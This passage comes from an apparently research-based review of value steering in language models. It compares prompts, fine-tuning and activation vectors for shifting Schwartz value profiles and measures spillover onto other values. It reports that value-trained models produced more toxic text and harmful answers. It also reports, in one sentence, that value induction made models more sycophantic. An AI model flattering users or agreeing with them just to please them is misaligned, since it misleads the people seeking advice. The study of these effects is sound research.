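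| Lower hedonism | 0.069 | 0.091 | 0.122 | 0.121 |
| Raise security | −0.118 | −0.148 | 0.101 | 0.121 |

For power, DPO had the higher tax but was the only method that worked on average. For stimulation, supervised fine-tuning achieved about three times the gain of DPO at almost the same tax. Neither method raised security. These results don't show that either method generally causes less coupling for the same gain. The supervised result for hedonism also comes from a single saved version of the model.

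In one of the paper's examples, set at a crowded health fair, the model at first guided families to the services and offered to watch their children. After being steered against power, it avoided directing anyone, waited quietly and let the families manage on their own. It gave up some authority, as intended, but also stopped helping. Chen and Shen chose their examples because the change was large, so this one illustrates spillover but doesn't show how common it is.

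### Harms outside the value profile

These scores cover only the ten values, so they would miss other changes, such as a greater willingness to insult people. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, looked for such changes by training 154 versions of Llama-2 7B, each towards a different value profile. Fourteen profiles were extreme, with one value or one higher-order group of values rated 6 and all other values rated 1. The other 140 came from respondents to the European Social Survey.

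One test gave the models 3,000 openings likely to lead to toxic text and counted how often at least one of ten continuations was toxic. Another measured how often the models described members of disfavoured social groups negatively. The table compares the average of the 154 versions with the original model and some alternatives.

| Version of Llama-2 7B | Openings with a toxic continuation | Negative descriptions |
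|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.02% | 7.59% |
| Value profile in the prompt | 17.71% | 16.31% |
| Trained on a value profile | 30.93% | 18.49% |
| Trained to follow instructions (Alpaca dataset) | 4.89% | 15.85% |
| Trained to summarise dialogues | 17.61% | 22.44% |

Training on value profiles raised the toxicity figure by about 14 percentage points, far more than in any other version. The training texts are not an obvious cause, since a toxicity classifier scored only five of more than 8,000 above 50%. Negative descriptions also increased, but this effect is less specific to training on values, because training on dialogue summaries increased them even more.

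Choi and colleagues then used regression across the 154 versions to relate the strength of each value to the share of harmful answers in different categories. These are the associations they discuss:

| Value | More harmful answers about | Fewer harmful answers about |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | – |
| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Abuse, deception, physical violence, terrorism, privacy violations |
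| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | – |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | – |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | – |
| Achievement | – | Hate speech, sexual content |
| Security | – | Tailored financial advice |

Some of these associations match findings about people. For example, Choi and colleagues cite research linking power and stimulation to interpersonal violence. Other associations seem to depend on the training texts. The arguments associated with power often included the claim that violence must be prevented, which may be why power was linked to fewer harmful answers about violence. Choi and colleagues found the link between universalism and deception hard to explain. Ten values and 25 categories give 250 possible associations, so a few could be due to chance.

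The researchers tested three of the links by telling models to disregard the value in question. GPT-4o scored how harmful the answers were, from 1 to 5. The trained versions in this test are those whose profiles put most weight on the value.

| Harm and related value | Original | Original, told to disregard the value | Trained | Trained, told to disregard the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content, self-direction | 4.31 | 3.96 | 4.10 | 2.45 |
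| Deception, universalism | 3.51 | 3.39 | 3.43 | 2.69 |
| Political campaigning, universalism | 3.94 | 3.55 | 3.50 | 2.65 |

The much larger drops in the trained versions suggest that the value contributed to the harmful answers. But the experiment did not test whether an instruction to disregard an unrelated value would also have made the models more cautious. Before the instruction, the trained versions scored slightly lower than the original model in all three categories. Training on universalism therefore increased deception compared with training on other profiles, but not compared with the original model.

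The size of these effects may differ in other models. Choi and colleagues repeated the test for negative descriptions on two sizes of Gemma 3, using 56 profiles. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training on value profiles raised the rate from 6.82% to 19.58%. In the 27-billion-parameter model, training raised it only from 16.77% to 17.98%, while putting the profile in the prompt raised it to 23.78%.

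Side effects can also be subtler than toxic text. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) reports that models became more validating and sycophantic. If the job-seeker already leaned towards the agency, such a model might recommend it just to agree with them, and a judge would still count the answer as a success in steering towards security.

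## When a change in another value counts as an error

Spillover scores count changes in untargeted values as errors, but some of those changes may be part of holding the target value. People who care a lot about power usually care less than others about universalism, which includes equality and protecting the natural world. A model that keeps its usual concern for universalism when playing such a person would have less spillover but may portray them less accurately.

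Some researchers build this view into their tests. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) states that good steering "correctly lifts compatible values and suppresses opposing ones". In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) expect the same from any model that properly understands human values.

### The argument and its premises

The argument is that people's values correlate in a known pattern and a model should express a value as people do, so steering a model toward power should also lower its universalism. Leaving universalism unchanged would then count as an error.

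The first premise has strong support. The human data that Rozen and colleagues use as a benchmark come from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and the values form a circle in the order that Schwartz's theory predicts. But these are correlations between people. People who put more weight on power tend to put less on universalism, but this doesn't show that universalism would fall if one person came to care more about power, and steering a model is more like changing one person's values than comparing different people.

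Some of the negative correlation is also arithmetic. Centred scores add up to zero, so if all ten values vary equally between people, the average correlation r between them has to satisfy

10 + 90r = 0

which gives r = −0.11. A weak negative correlation between two centred values is therefore no sign that they conflict.

The pattern is also only a tendency, and it implies a limited amount of change. For a target value v and another value w, the change in w that the human pattern predicts is

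expected change in w = r · (s(w) / s(v)) · change in v

where r is the correlation between the two values across people, and s(w) and s(v) are their standard deviations. Suppose the correlation between power and universalism is −0.5 and both vary equally. Raising power by 1 point should then lower universalism by half a point, and a model that lowers it by 2 points has produced a caricature. Even with that correlation, about one person in six would be above average on both values, if the scores follow a normal distribution.

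Whether the second premise holds depends on the purpose of the steering. A researcher who wants a model to simulate survey respondents needs the human pattern, because without it the simulated population would be unrealistic. Someone who wants advice hasn't asked the model to act like a typical person. People who value achievement tend to value power too, but the job-seeker's target sets achievement at +0.9 and power at −0.2. A model that followed the human pattern would therefore talk to the job-seeker about rank and authority more than the target allows.

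### Targets that fix other values and targets that leave them free

A target profile with high power and high universalism is a clearer counterexample. A candidate for public office might want control over budgets and appointments to cut pollution and protect minorities. If a model raises power and lowers universalism, it reproduces the usual human pattern but misrepresents this candidate. This is a real risk, since Kim and colleagues found that models asked for two opposed values tend to prioritise one over the other.

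Whether a change is an error therefore depends on what the target specifies for that value. If the target fixes the value, either at a new level or at its baseline, any departure from that level is an error, even if people would change in a similar way. If the target leaves the value free, an experimenter can ignore changes in it or, if the aim is to imitate people, compare them with the change that the formula above predicts.

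A request to "put security first" lets the other nine values change as long as they rank below security, whereas the job-seeker's list of ten scores fixes every value. A study that scores both kinds of request in the same way will either count allowed changes as errors under the first or overlook real errors under the second.

### How prompts change the rest of the profile

Rozen and colleagues tested whether models reproduce the human pattern when the prompt doesn't describe it. They gave six models the 57-item PVQ 300 times with each of five prompts, and treated each conversation as one respondent. They did this at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. The other four added a name, a demographic description, a short persona that the model had written, or the Value Anchor phrase for one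 value.

For each set of 300 respondents, they calculated the correlations between the 19 refined values. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the values on a flat map, with strongly correlated values close together. After aligning each map with the human one, they added up the squared distances between matching points, so identical maps would score 0.

| Prompt | Distance from the human map (lowest to highest) |
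|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Demographic description | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Name | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Written persona | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value Anchor | 0.10 to 0.23 |

The Value Anchor prompt gave the closest match in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and temperature, and tied for closest in another. The poor results for the basic prompt are hard to interpret, because the models gave nearly the same answers each time, and correlations mean little when scores barely vary.

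The match was close because the anchor changed the whole profile in an orderly way. In every model except Gemma 2 9B, the anchored value scored highest, its neighbours scored nearly as high, and scores fell with distance around the circle. The prompt described only one value, and spillover produced the rest of the profile. This is good evidence that spillover from a prompt can resemble the pattern of human values.

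It is weaker evidence about the size of the changes, because correlations don't measure size. If the anchors moved every value three times as far as people differ from each other, the map would look the same. The prompt also asks the model to answer "as a person", which encourages it to fill in the other values. The models' training data may also have included the questionnaire or descriptions of Schwartz's circle.

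### Steering GPT-4o towards each value

Han and colleagues built the Value Portrait benchmark partly to avoid relying on questionnaires that models may have seen. They collected 104 questions from chatbot conversations and advice forums, and GPT-4o wrote five answers to each. Then 681 people rated how similar the answers were to their own thoughts, with about 46 rating each answer. An answer became a test item for a value if these ratings correlated at 0.3 or more with the raters' own PVQ scores for that value. To score a model, the researchers have it rate the same answers and centre the results.

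They then steered GPT-4o with a system prompt that named and defined one value. Steering towards power raised power by 0.55 and achievement by 0.49, and lowered universalism by 1.10. Schwartz's theory predicts the direction of all three changes. The table shows the error in universalism under different targets. The second row again assumes a correlation of −0.5 and equal variation.

| Target for universalism | Error |
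|---|---|
| Left free | None |
| The change expected in people (−0.28) | 0.82 |
| No change | 1.10 |
| A rise of 0.50 | 1.60 |

Universalism fell twice as far as power rose. If the two values vary equally among people, even a perfect negative correlation would predict a fall of only 0.55, the same size as the rise in power. GPT-4o therefore seems to have exaggerated the human pattern. However, different items measure the two values, so a point may not mean quite the same for both.

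Han and colleagues list pairs of values that behaved as expected, and their full results mostly fit the same pattern. Calculations from those results show that values next to the target on the circle rose in 17 of 20 cases, by about 0.2 on average, and values directly opposite the target fell in eight of ten cases, also by about 0.2 on average.

Security and self-direction are the exceptions among the opposite values, because steering towards either one raised the other. Steering towards security raised self-direction by 0.84 and security itself by only 0.56. This may not be specific to GPT-4o, since Jin and colleagues' vectors for the two values also pointed in similar directions. For the job-seeker, a request for security could also produce praise of independence.

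The target value rose the most in only four of the ten tests. The worst case was benevolence, which rose by 0.11 when it was the target, while security rose by 1.08. Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence.

Their demographic tests suggest another explanation. Giving GPT-4o any profile at all seems to make it less benevolent and more concerned with security. On the same benchmark, they gave it 25 profiles that mentioned no values, such as "Your gender is male". Every one lowered benevolence, by 0.45 on average, and raised security, by 0.33. All but one lowered universalism, by 0.34 on average. Compared with the average for these profiles, steering towards benevolence raised benevolence by 0.56 and security by 0.75. Security still rose more, but the gap is much smaller. About a third of the fall in universalism under the power prompt may also be an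 effect of giving the model any profile.

### A consistency score of about one half

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, measure agreement with the human pattern as a single score. They use it to check the prompts that control agents' values in their main experiment, which simulates a community of agents competing for scarce resources. Each of the ten basic values has one prompt that supports it and one that rejects it.

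They start from published correlations between people's values. A value counts as positively related to the target if the correlation is above 0.08, and as negatively related if it is below −0.2. They leave out everything in between. Then

consistency = related values that moved in the predicted direction / all related values

Suppose a target has three positively related values and two negatively related ones. If a supporting prompt raises two of the three and lowers one of the two, the consistency is 3/5 = 0.6. The size of each change doesn't matter.

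Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-32B and a Mistral model on the PVQ and on ValueBench, a collection of items from psychological questionnaires. Average consistency ranged from 0.47 to 0.51, but the expected score would be about 0.5 if each related value moved up or down at random. A prompt that raised every value would also score 0.5 for any target with equal numbers of positively and negatively related values. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call the scores high and conclude that the changes largely agree with Schwartz's theory.

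The score therefore can't show that the prompts reproduced the human pattern. The pattern could still hold for particular values, because an average of 0.5 could combine near-perfect scores for some targets with near-zero scores for others. Zhang and colleagues describe consistency as an auxiliary diagnostic, not a precise measure of structure. Reporting it for each value, next to the score from randomly shuffled changes, would make it more informative.

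The low scores are surprising because some of the prompts describe related values outright. For example, the prompt against self-direction describes someone who prioritises "obedience, tradition, and the security of established norms". The scores may be low because the researchers seem to have used raw ratings. If a prompt makes a model rate everything higher, the opposed values rise too and count as failures. Centring the ratings first might give a different result.

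The same prompts moved the target value in the intended direction by an average of 38% to 49% of the length of the scale. Prompts can apparently control one value strongly without clear evidence that the other values follow a human pattern.

### Steering vectors arranged in a circle

Abootorabi and colleagues looked for the human pattern in the models' hidden states. They used 20 values, the 19 refined ones plus objectivity, and placed them 18 degrees apart on the circle. For each value, they took 200 questions, each with one answer that expressed the value and one that was neutral. They applied seven methods of activation steering and recorded the average change each method made to the hidden state, which gave one vector per value for each method.

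After subtracting the average of the 20 vectors from each one, they calculated the cosine similarity between every pair. They compared the results with the similarities that a perfect circle would produce:

T(a, b) = cos(18° · k)

where k is the number of steps between values a and b by the shorter route. Neighbours should have a similarity of 0.95, values five steps apart 0, and values on opposite sides −1. The final score is Spearman's correlation between the measured and predicted similarities over all 190 pairs.

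Contrast methods, such as contrastive activation addition (CAA), find a vector by comparing the hidden states that the two kinds of answer produce. Optimisation methods search for a vector that makes the model more likely to choose the preferred answer. The table gives each method's match with the circle and its accuracy gain, the percentage-point rise in how often the model picked the answer expressing the target value.

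| Method | Type | Match, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Match, Llama 3.1 8B | Gain, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Contrast | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| CAA | Contrast | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | Contrast | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | Contrast | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | Optimisation | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | Optimisation | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
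| COLD-Steer | Optimisation | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

On Qwen, OPT steered almost as well as SAS, although its vectors had hardly any of the circular structure. A vector can therefore steer towards a value without reflecting how that value relates to others. An optimisation method can produce any direction that leads to the preferred answer, including a shortcut. On Llama, three of the contrast methods gained more than twice as much as any optimisation method, which contradicts Abootorabi and colleagues' claim that the two types of method steer the target about equally well.

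A correlation of 0.51 is moderate. The unsteered Qwen model's activations already had a correlation of 0.22, so contrast methods seem to strengthen a pattern that is partly there. The paper's very small p-values overstate the certainty, because the 190 pairs come from only 20 vectors and aren't independent. The difference between the two types of method remained when the researchers used new examples and when they paraphrased all the texts, which is more convincing than the p-values.

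Some of the structure may come from the labels on the texts. Most examples derive from arguments that people had labelled with one or more values. If many arguments are labelled with both power and achievement, the two vectors will be similar partly because they come from similar texts. The researchers repeated the test with a set in which about half the examples had a single label. On Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA. The correlation for unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change in examples may explain part of the drop for SAS and CAA.

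The match was also weaker, at 0.33 for SAS and 0.24 for CAA, in the version of Qwen trained to follow instructions, which is the kind of model most people use when they ask for advice.

To see whether the geometry affected answers, the researchers steered towards each value and measured accuracy on the other 19. They subtracted the average effect of each steered value and the average effect on each tested value to remove general shifts like those GPT-4o showed with any profile. With contrast methods, the remaining effects tended to decline with distance around the circle. Optimisation methods showed little of this pattern on Qwen and the reverse pattern on Llama.

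Their main score for these side effects multiplies each remaining effect by cos(18° · k) and averages the results. A method that changed only the target would score zero, the same as a method whose side effects had no pattern. Yet changing only the target would be ideal for the candidate who wants power and universalism, or the job-seeker who wants achievement without power. The score measures how human-like the side effects are, so it shouldn't be used to measure precision. These results also don't show that optimisation methods are better for such targets, because side effects without a pattern aren't necessarily smaller.

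### Predicting spillover from the model's own answers

The human pattern may also be a poor guide to what a model will do. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* that the structure of models' values differs from the one in Schwartz's theory. They represent the models' structure as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one value to another means that changing the first should change the second.

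The researchers built graphs for two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, using 17 values from ValueBench. Most of these values, such as resilience and social cynicism, are not among Schwartz's ten. The models answered the questions while playing 100 invented people, each with a name, gender, job and personality type, and once with no role. The researchers combined each of these 101 settings with 25 interventions on the model's activations, which gave 2,525 sets of scores. Each intervention amplified one feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many separate features. An algorithm then identified pairs of values that remained related after accounting for the other values, and inferred the direction of the arrows where possible.

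For comparison, GPT-4o drew a reference graph based on Schwartz's theory. Kang and colleagues tested both graphs on 25 new roles and new questions. The table shows how often values changed when each graph predicted a change and when it predicted none. A good graph has a high first rate and a low second one.

| Model and type of steering | Model's own graph | Reference graph |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, roles | 0.69 and 0.56 | 0.51 and 0.60 |
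| Gemma 2B, features | 0.57 and 0.51 | 0.43 and 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, roles | 0.57 and 0.47 | 0.45 and 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, features | 0.74 and 0.46 | 0.49 and 0.55 |

The models' own graphs predicted changes better than the reference graph in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. In all four rows, the values that the reference graph marked as stable changed more often than those it marked as changing.

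This counts against GPT-4o's graph more than against Schwartz's theory. The theory describes which values are compatible, not which ones cause changes in others. It places values on a circle, where almost every value has some relation to the target, and a graph with arrows between only some values loses much of that information. The test also recorded only whether a value changed, so a rise in universalism after steering towards power would have counted the same as a fall. The results therefore don't contradict those of Rozen and colleagues or Abootorabi and colleagues, who measured whether related values moved together or apart. The models' own graphs also had an advantage because they came from the same models under the same kinds of steering.

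Even so, a forecast based on a model's own answers is probably more useful to someone with a fixed target. If earlier tests show that raising achievement in a model also raises power, an experimenter can add a request to hold power down and measure the result. Predicting the rise in power doesn't make it acceptable, because the job-seeker's target is still −0.2 whether the rise is typical of people, the model or both.

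## Matching several target values at once

Most experiments described so far steer towards one value at a time, but a profile includes several. The job-seeker wants more emphasis on security and achievement in the same answer, and no extra emphasis on power. A method that can raise each value separately may still fail to produce this combination.

Matching several target values at once is difficult partly because steering vectors can overlap. If the vectors for security and achievement both contain a tendency to give firm opinions, adding them pushes the model towards firm opinions twice. Prompts have a similar problem, because each extra instruction can weaken the effect of the others. When Kim and colleagues set targets for five values in one prompt, the strongest target dominated. A single answer also can't always reflect every target. If a user is choosing between two jobs, for example,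 the answer can recommend only one.

Satisfying several values at once is harder than satisfying each one separately, even when the values don't conflict. If a question involves four values and a model satisfies each 87% of the time, it satisfies all four only 57% of the time, assuming the failures are independent. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of about this size in a test of workplace advice. An unsteered Qwen2.5-7B complied with 86.7% of the individual values, but with every relevant value in only 60.8% of the scenarios.

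### Training on a whole profile

One response is to train the model on the complete profile, so that there are no separate interventions to combine. Kang, Park and colleagues called this approach value injection in *From Values to Opinions* (2023). They fine-tuned models towards 128 target profiles by training them to generate arguments and answer questions. They gave the models the PVQ and calculated the squared error between the answers and the whole target profile. They also tested how well the models predicted people's opinions and behaviour. The value-injected models did better than the baselines.

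The tests on opinions and behaviour are the stronger evidence, because training a model to answer questions about values is close to training it for a questionnaire. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) point out a practical drawback in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, which is that methods of this kind require either retraining or several saved models whenever the requested priorities change. For advice to individuals, it would be more convenient to have one component per value and combine them differently for each person.

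### Two target values for each person and question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh built a system of this kind and used it to compare prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on the same profiles and questions. For each question, the system picks the person's two most important values, after weighting by relevance. All three methods receive the same two targets, so differences in the results should reflect the method and not the amount of information. Poole and Jahanbakhsh stopped at two because steering with more vectors tended to weaken each one's effect and make the answers less coherent.

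The test required questions in which values conflict, so language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas covering 132 pairs of values, about 12 per pair. In one dilemma, a photographer has been offered a six-month residency but also organises medicine deliveries for elderly neighbours and helps a sister with newborn twins. GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini checked that the two sides conflicted and that each was defensible, although GPT-5 had also helped to write the dilemmas. Such conflicts also occur in ordinary use, though the evidence is limited. In a sample of 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, a classifier found 92 requests for personal advice, 23 of which involved conflicting values.

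Ten of the 12 dilemmas for each pair supplied the contrasting texts for the steering vectors and the fine-tuning. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used one of the other two to tune the steering strength and kept the last for the final test. With 132 test dilemmas and 152 people, each method produced 20,064 answers. The researchers chose the people from a group of 959 to be as different from each other as possible, and each of the 19 refined values was the top priority of eight of them. This tests the system on a wide range of profiles, but the average results don't show how well it would work for the general population.

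GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, on the same 1 to 6 scale as the PVQ. Only the values relevant to the dilemma counted towards the scores. The top-k score here is the number of values in both the person's top k and the answer's top k, divided by the number in either. For example, if the person's top two are security and achievement, and the answer's are security and benevolence, the score is 1/3, not 1/2.

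A second judge, GPT-4o, rated from 1 to 5 how well the reasoning in each answer supported its recommendation. The judge was instructed not to reward or penalise the stance itself.

### How the three methods compared

The table gives the results for the main model, Llama 3.1 8B. The "two-value prompt" names the two targets and lists up to two relevant values to put below them.

| Condition | Rank correlation | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 | Logical quality |
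|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA and two-value prompt | 0.522 | 0.126 | 0.412 | 0.608 | 0.637 | 3.41 |
| Activation steering and two-value prompt | 0.478 | 0.133 | 0.402 | 0.563 | 0.625 | 3.16 |
| LoRA | 0.377 | 0.139 | 0.335 | 0.500 | 0.602 | 3.70 |
| Two-value prompt | 0.372 | 0.141 | 0.348 | 0.500 | 0.594 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 0.151 | 0.322 | 0.481 | 0.587 | 3.46 |
| Prompt with the full profile | 0.292 | 0.152 | 0.337 | 0.445 | 0.573 | 3.64 |
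| Prompt with demographics | 0.133 | 0.172 | 0.224 | 0.368 | 0.530 | 3.95 |
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 0.176 | 0.224 | 0.367 | 0.530 | 4.00 |

Used separately, LoRA and the two-value prompt were about equally precise, and activation steering was slightly less precise. Combining the prompt with either LoRA or activation steering worked much better, but the separate gains didn't fully add up. The prompt raised the rank correlation by 0.241 over the unpersonalised model, and LoRA raised it by 0.246. Adding both gains would give a correlation of 0.618, but the combination reached 0.522. For the prompt with activation steering, the sum would be 0.577, but the combination reached 0.478. Both combinations kept about 80% of the summed gains.

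Telling the model the person's age, gender, politics and ethnicity had almost no effect, so these details were a poor substitute for the person's value profile in this test.

The comparison between the two value prompts is harder to interpret. The full-profile prompt contained more information than the two-value prompt but had a lower rank correlation (0.292 against 0.372). Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute the two-value prompt's advantage to selecting the values that matter for the question and contrasting them with less important ones. Their own check suggests that most of the advantage comes from the contrast. When they removed the list of lower-priority values from the two-value prompt, its rank correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295 in a smaller sample, almost the same as the full profile's 0.292. The full-profile prompt also labelled some values as low priority, but it contained no instruction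 to put other values ahead of them. Adding that instruction would show whether selection helps.

How the methods rank also depends on the model. On Qwen3-8B, the two-value prompt alone reached 0.541, activation steering alone 0.343 and LoRA alone 0.249. Adding LoRA to the prompt raised the result to 0.593, but adding activation steering barely changed it (0.543). Poole and Jahanbakhsh didn't tune activation steering as carefully for Qwen, so it might have done better with other settings. They suggest that Qwen follows explicit instructions more closely, which leaves less for the internal methods to add. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which they could only prompt, the two-value prompt again did better than the full profile (0.354 against 0.214).

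A rank correlation of 0.522 is a clear improvement but far from a match. The design causes part of the shortfall, because the model receives only the names of the two target values, without their scores or any information about other relevant values in the middle of the profile.

The choice of judges may also favour LoRA. GPT-4o wrote the full-length answers that LoRA trained on, and the closely related GPT-4o-mini rated the results, so LoRA could have learned a writing style that GPT-4o-mini rates as expressing certain values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked the ratings with 51 people, but only for the two-value prompt and the unpersonalised model. Their average rating for the two target values was 4.44 without personalisation and 4.62 with it, while their ratings of the other values barely changed. The prompt therefore seems to have affected the target values, but by only about a fifth of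 a point on a six-point scale.

### The cost in reasoning quality

More precise answers were usually less well reasoned. On Llama, logical quality fell by 0.18 points with the two-value prompt alone, 0.59 with the prompt and LoRA, and 0.83 with the prompt and activation steering. On Qwen, the prompt and activation steering together scored 2.74, below the level the judge's instructions define as adequate.

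The judge's scores may overstate the loss. In a second study, 52 people rated some of the same Llama answers using the same instructions. Their average ratings were 4.10 for the unpersonalised model, 4.04 for the two-value prompt and 3.88 for LoRA with the prompt, compared with 3.97, 3.88 and 3.41 from the judge. The drop from the unpersonalised model to LoRA with the prompt was therefore 0.22 in the human ratings and 0.56 in the judge's. The human ratings are noisy, since two people rating the same answer agreed only slightly more often than chance. The study also left out activation steering, which had the lowest scores.

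The answers to the photographer's dilemma show what this loss can look like. The person values achievement, self-direction and control over resources most, and dependability moderately. The system chose achievement and self-direction as its two targets, and every answer based on the person's values recommended the residency. The unpersonalised answer and the one based on demographics recommended staying at home. With LoRA and the prompt, the model suggested delegating the existing commitments. With activation steering, it never mentioned the neighbours or the sister. When the researchers added the prompt to activation steering, the model mixed up the two options, warning that "staying with the residency might mean passing on the chance" to create something important.

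All the answers that recommend the residency get the person's top priorities right. Those that ignore the neighbours still miss the profile, because dependability is one of its more important values and part of the dilemma. The base prompt contributes to this omission by telling the model to take a clear side in two to four sentences.

### Correcting for overlapping vectors

Instead of limiting the number of targets, Pan and colleagues adjust the steering vectors for their overlap. Suppose each value k has a steering vector dₖ of length 1. To steer several values at once, the usual method adds a weighted sum to the hidden state:

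h' = h + Σ αₖdₖ

where αₖ is the coefficient for value k. The person's request is a separate list of weights w, such as 1.6 for security and 0.9 for achievement. Pan and colleagues connect the two lists with a matrix H:

α = Hw

Ordinary methods use the requested weights directly as coefficients. This amounts to assuming that H is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers it multiplies unchanged.

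That assumption causes errors when vectors overlap. The total push along the vector for value j is

pushⱼ = Σ Gⱼₖαₖ

where Gⱼₖ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for j and k, and the sum runs over all the values. The table of all these similarities is called the Gram matrix, G. If α = w, the push is Gw, which equals the request only if the vectors don't overlap. To make the push equal w, the coefficients have to undo the effect of G, so the correction is

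H = G⁻¹

where G⁻¹ is the inverse of G. The total push is then GG⁻¹w = w.

Suppose the vectors for security and achievement have a cosine similarity of 0.6, an invented figure. Then

G = [1, 0.6; 0.6, 1]

G⁻¹ = [1.5625, −0.9375; −0.9375, 1.5625]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The table shows what happens to the job-seeker's request, treating the two scores as weights.

| Method | Coefficient for security | Coefficient for achievement | Push along security | Push along achievement |
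|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (H is the identity) | 1.60 | 0.90 | 2.14 | 1.86 |
| Corrected (H = G⁻¹) | 1.66 | −0.09 | 1.60 | 0.90 |

The ordinary method steers both values too far and shrinks the gap between them from 0.70 to 0.28. Although the request is for more achievement, the corrected method subtracts a little of the achievement vector because the security vector already raises achievement slightly more than requested.

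The correction becomes less practical as the vectors get more similar. With a cosine of 0.95, producing 1 unit of security and no achievement requires coefficients of about 10.3 and −9.7. These two large pushes nearly cancel, so the result depends on small differences between the vectors.

The equation guarantees only the size of the push at the layer where the method adds it. Later layers can still turn a push towards security into text about achievement, so researchers need to test the correction on the model's answers.

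### A test on questions about the climate

Pan and colleagues tested the correction on questions about climate change, using four broad values: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations. These values are based on a longer list that drew partly on Schwartz's theory, but they are not Schwartz's own. A judge model compared each steered answer with an unsteered answer to the same question and chose the one that put more emphasis on a given value. If steering has no effect on that value, the steered answer should win about 50% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The net steering effect is the win rate for the target value minus the average win rate for the other three.

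The main experiment used Llama 3.2 3B and 200 questions, and each request was for a single value. The table includes three ways of finding the vectors. "Averages" are mean differences between answers written from a value's standpoint and neutral answers. "Main axis" vectors come from a principal component analysis of such differences, and "probe" vectors come from classifiers that detect whether a question involves the value.

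| Vectors | Corrected | Win rate, target value | Win rate, other values | Net effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | No | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Averages | Yes | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |
| Main axis | No | 53.3% | 49.6% | 3.7 |
| Main axis | Yes | 57.5% | 49.5% | 7.8 |
| Probe | No | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8 |

Corrected averages produced the largest net effect, but most of it came from lowering the other values' win rates, and the target's win rate rose by only 1.6 points. Pan and colleagues count this as success because they consider any win rate at or below 50% ideal for the other values. For someone who wants the other values left alone, a decrease is also an error. The average win rate for the other values was 0.6 points from no change without the correction and 7.1 points with it. The corrected main-axis vectors look more precise by this standard, since they raised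 the target and left the average for the other values close to 50%. However, they failed on social justice, where the other values rose and the target did not.

Human judgements of 240 comparisons support only part of the result. For the target value, people preferred the steered answer in 33% of comparisons with the correction and 15% without it. For the other values, they preferred it in 14% with the correction and 12% without it. People apparently noticed a stronger effect on the target, but not the reduced emphasis on other values that accounts for most of the gain in the judge's scores.

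Some of the gain could also come from using a longer vector, because the correction lengthens the vector unless it is rescaled afterwards. In the example above, a request for security alone makes it 1.25 times as long. In a small test with 20 questions, raising the strength of the uncorrected averages from 26 to 45 increased their net effect from 4.4 to 11.7 points, slightly more than the corrected version's 10.4 points at 26. But at each strength tested, the corrected version had the larger effect, reaching 32.7 points at 45, so a longer vector probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

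The correction also helped in other settings. For the averages, it raised the net effect by two to three points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 4.7 points on Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers divided the climate questions into eight values instead of four, the uncorrected vectors had a net effect of −3.5 points, meaning the other values gained more than the target. The correction raised it to +9.0 points. In a separate experiment on medical ethics, it raised the net effect from 2.5 to 14.2 points.

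Simply asking the model to emphasise the target value worked about as well as the corrected vectors. It had a net effect of 16.9 points, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Depending on the wording, the effect on 50 of the questions ranged from 12.6 points for a plain request to 29.2 for a prompt that assigned a persona, such as an environmental justice advocate. Combining the plain request with corrected steering at half strength produced an effect of 27.7 points on 100 questions, compared with 17.1 for the request alone and 12.9 for full-strength steering alone.

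### When the request includes several values

The correction is meant for requests that combine values, but the evidence for such requests is much weaker. Pan and colleagues tried five combinations on 100 questions each, using the averages. The prompt named which values to emphasise and which not to emphasise. The net effect in this test is the average win rate for the requested values minus the average for the rest.

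| Requested values | Uncorrected | Corrected | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, social justice | −5.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Accuracy, future generations | 0.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Technology and economics, future generations | 0.5 | −1.3 | 6.0 |
| Accuracy, technology and economics, social justice | −6.0 | −3.7 | 4.3 |
| Accuracy, social justice, future generations | −2.5 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Average | −2.6 | 1.9 | 6.2 |

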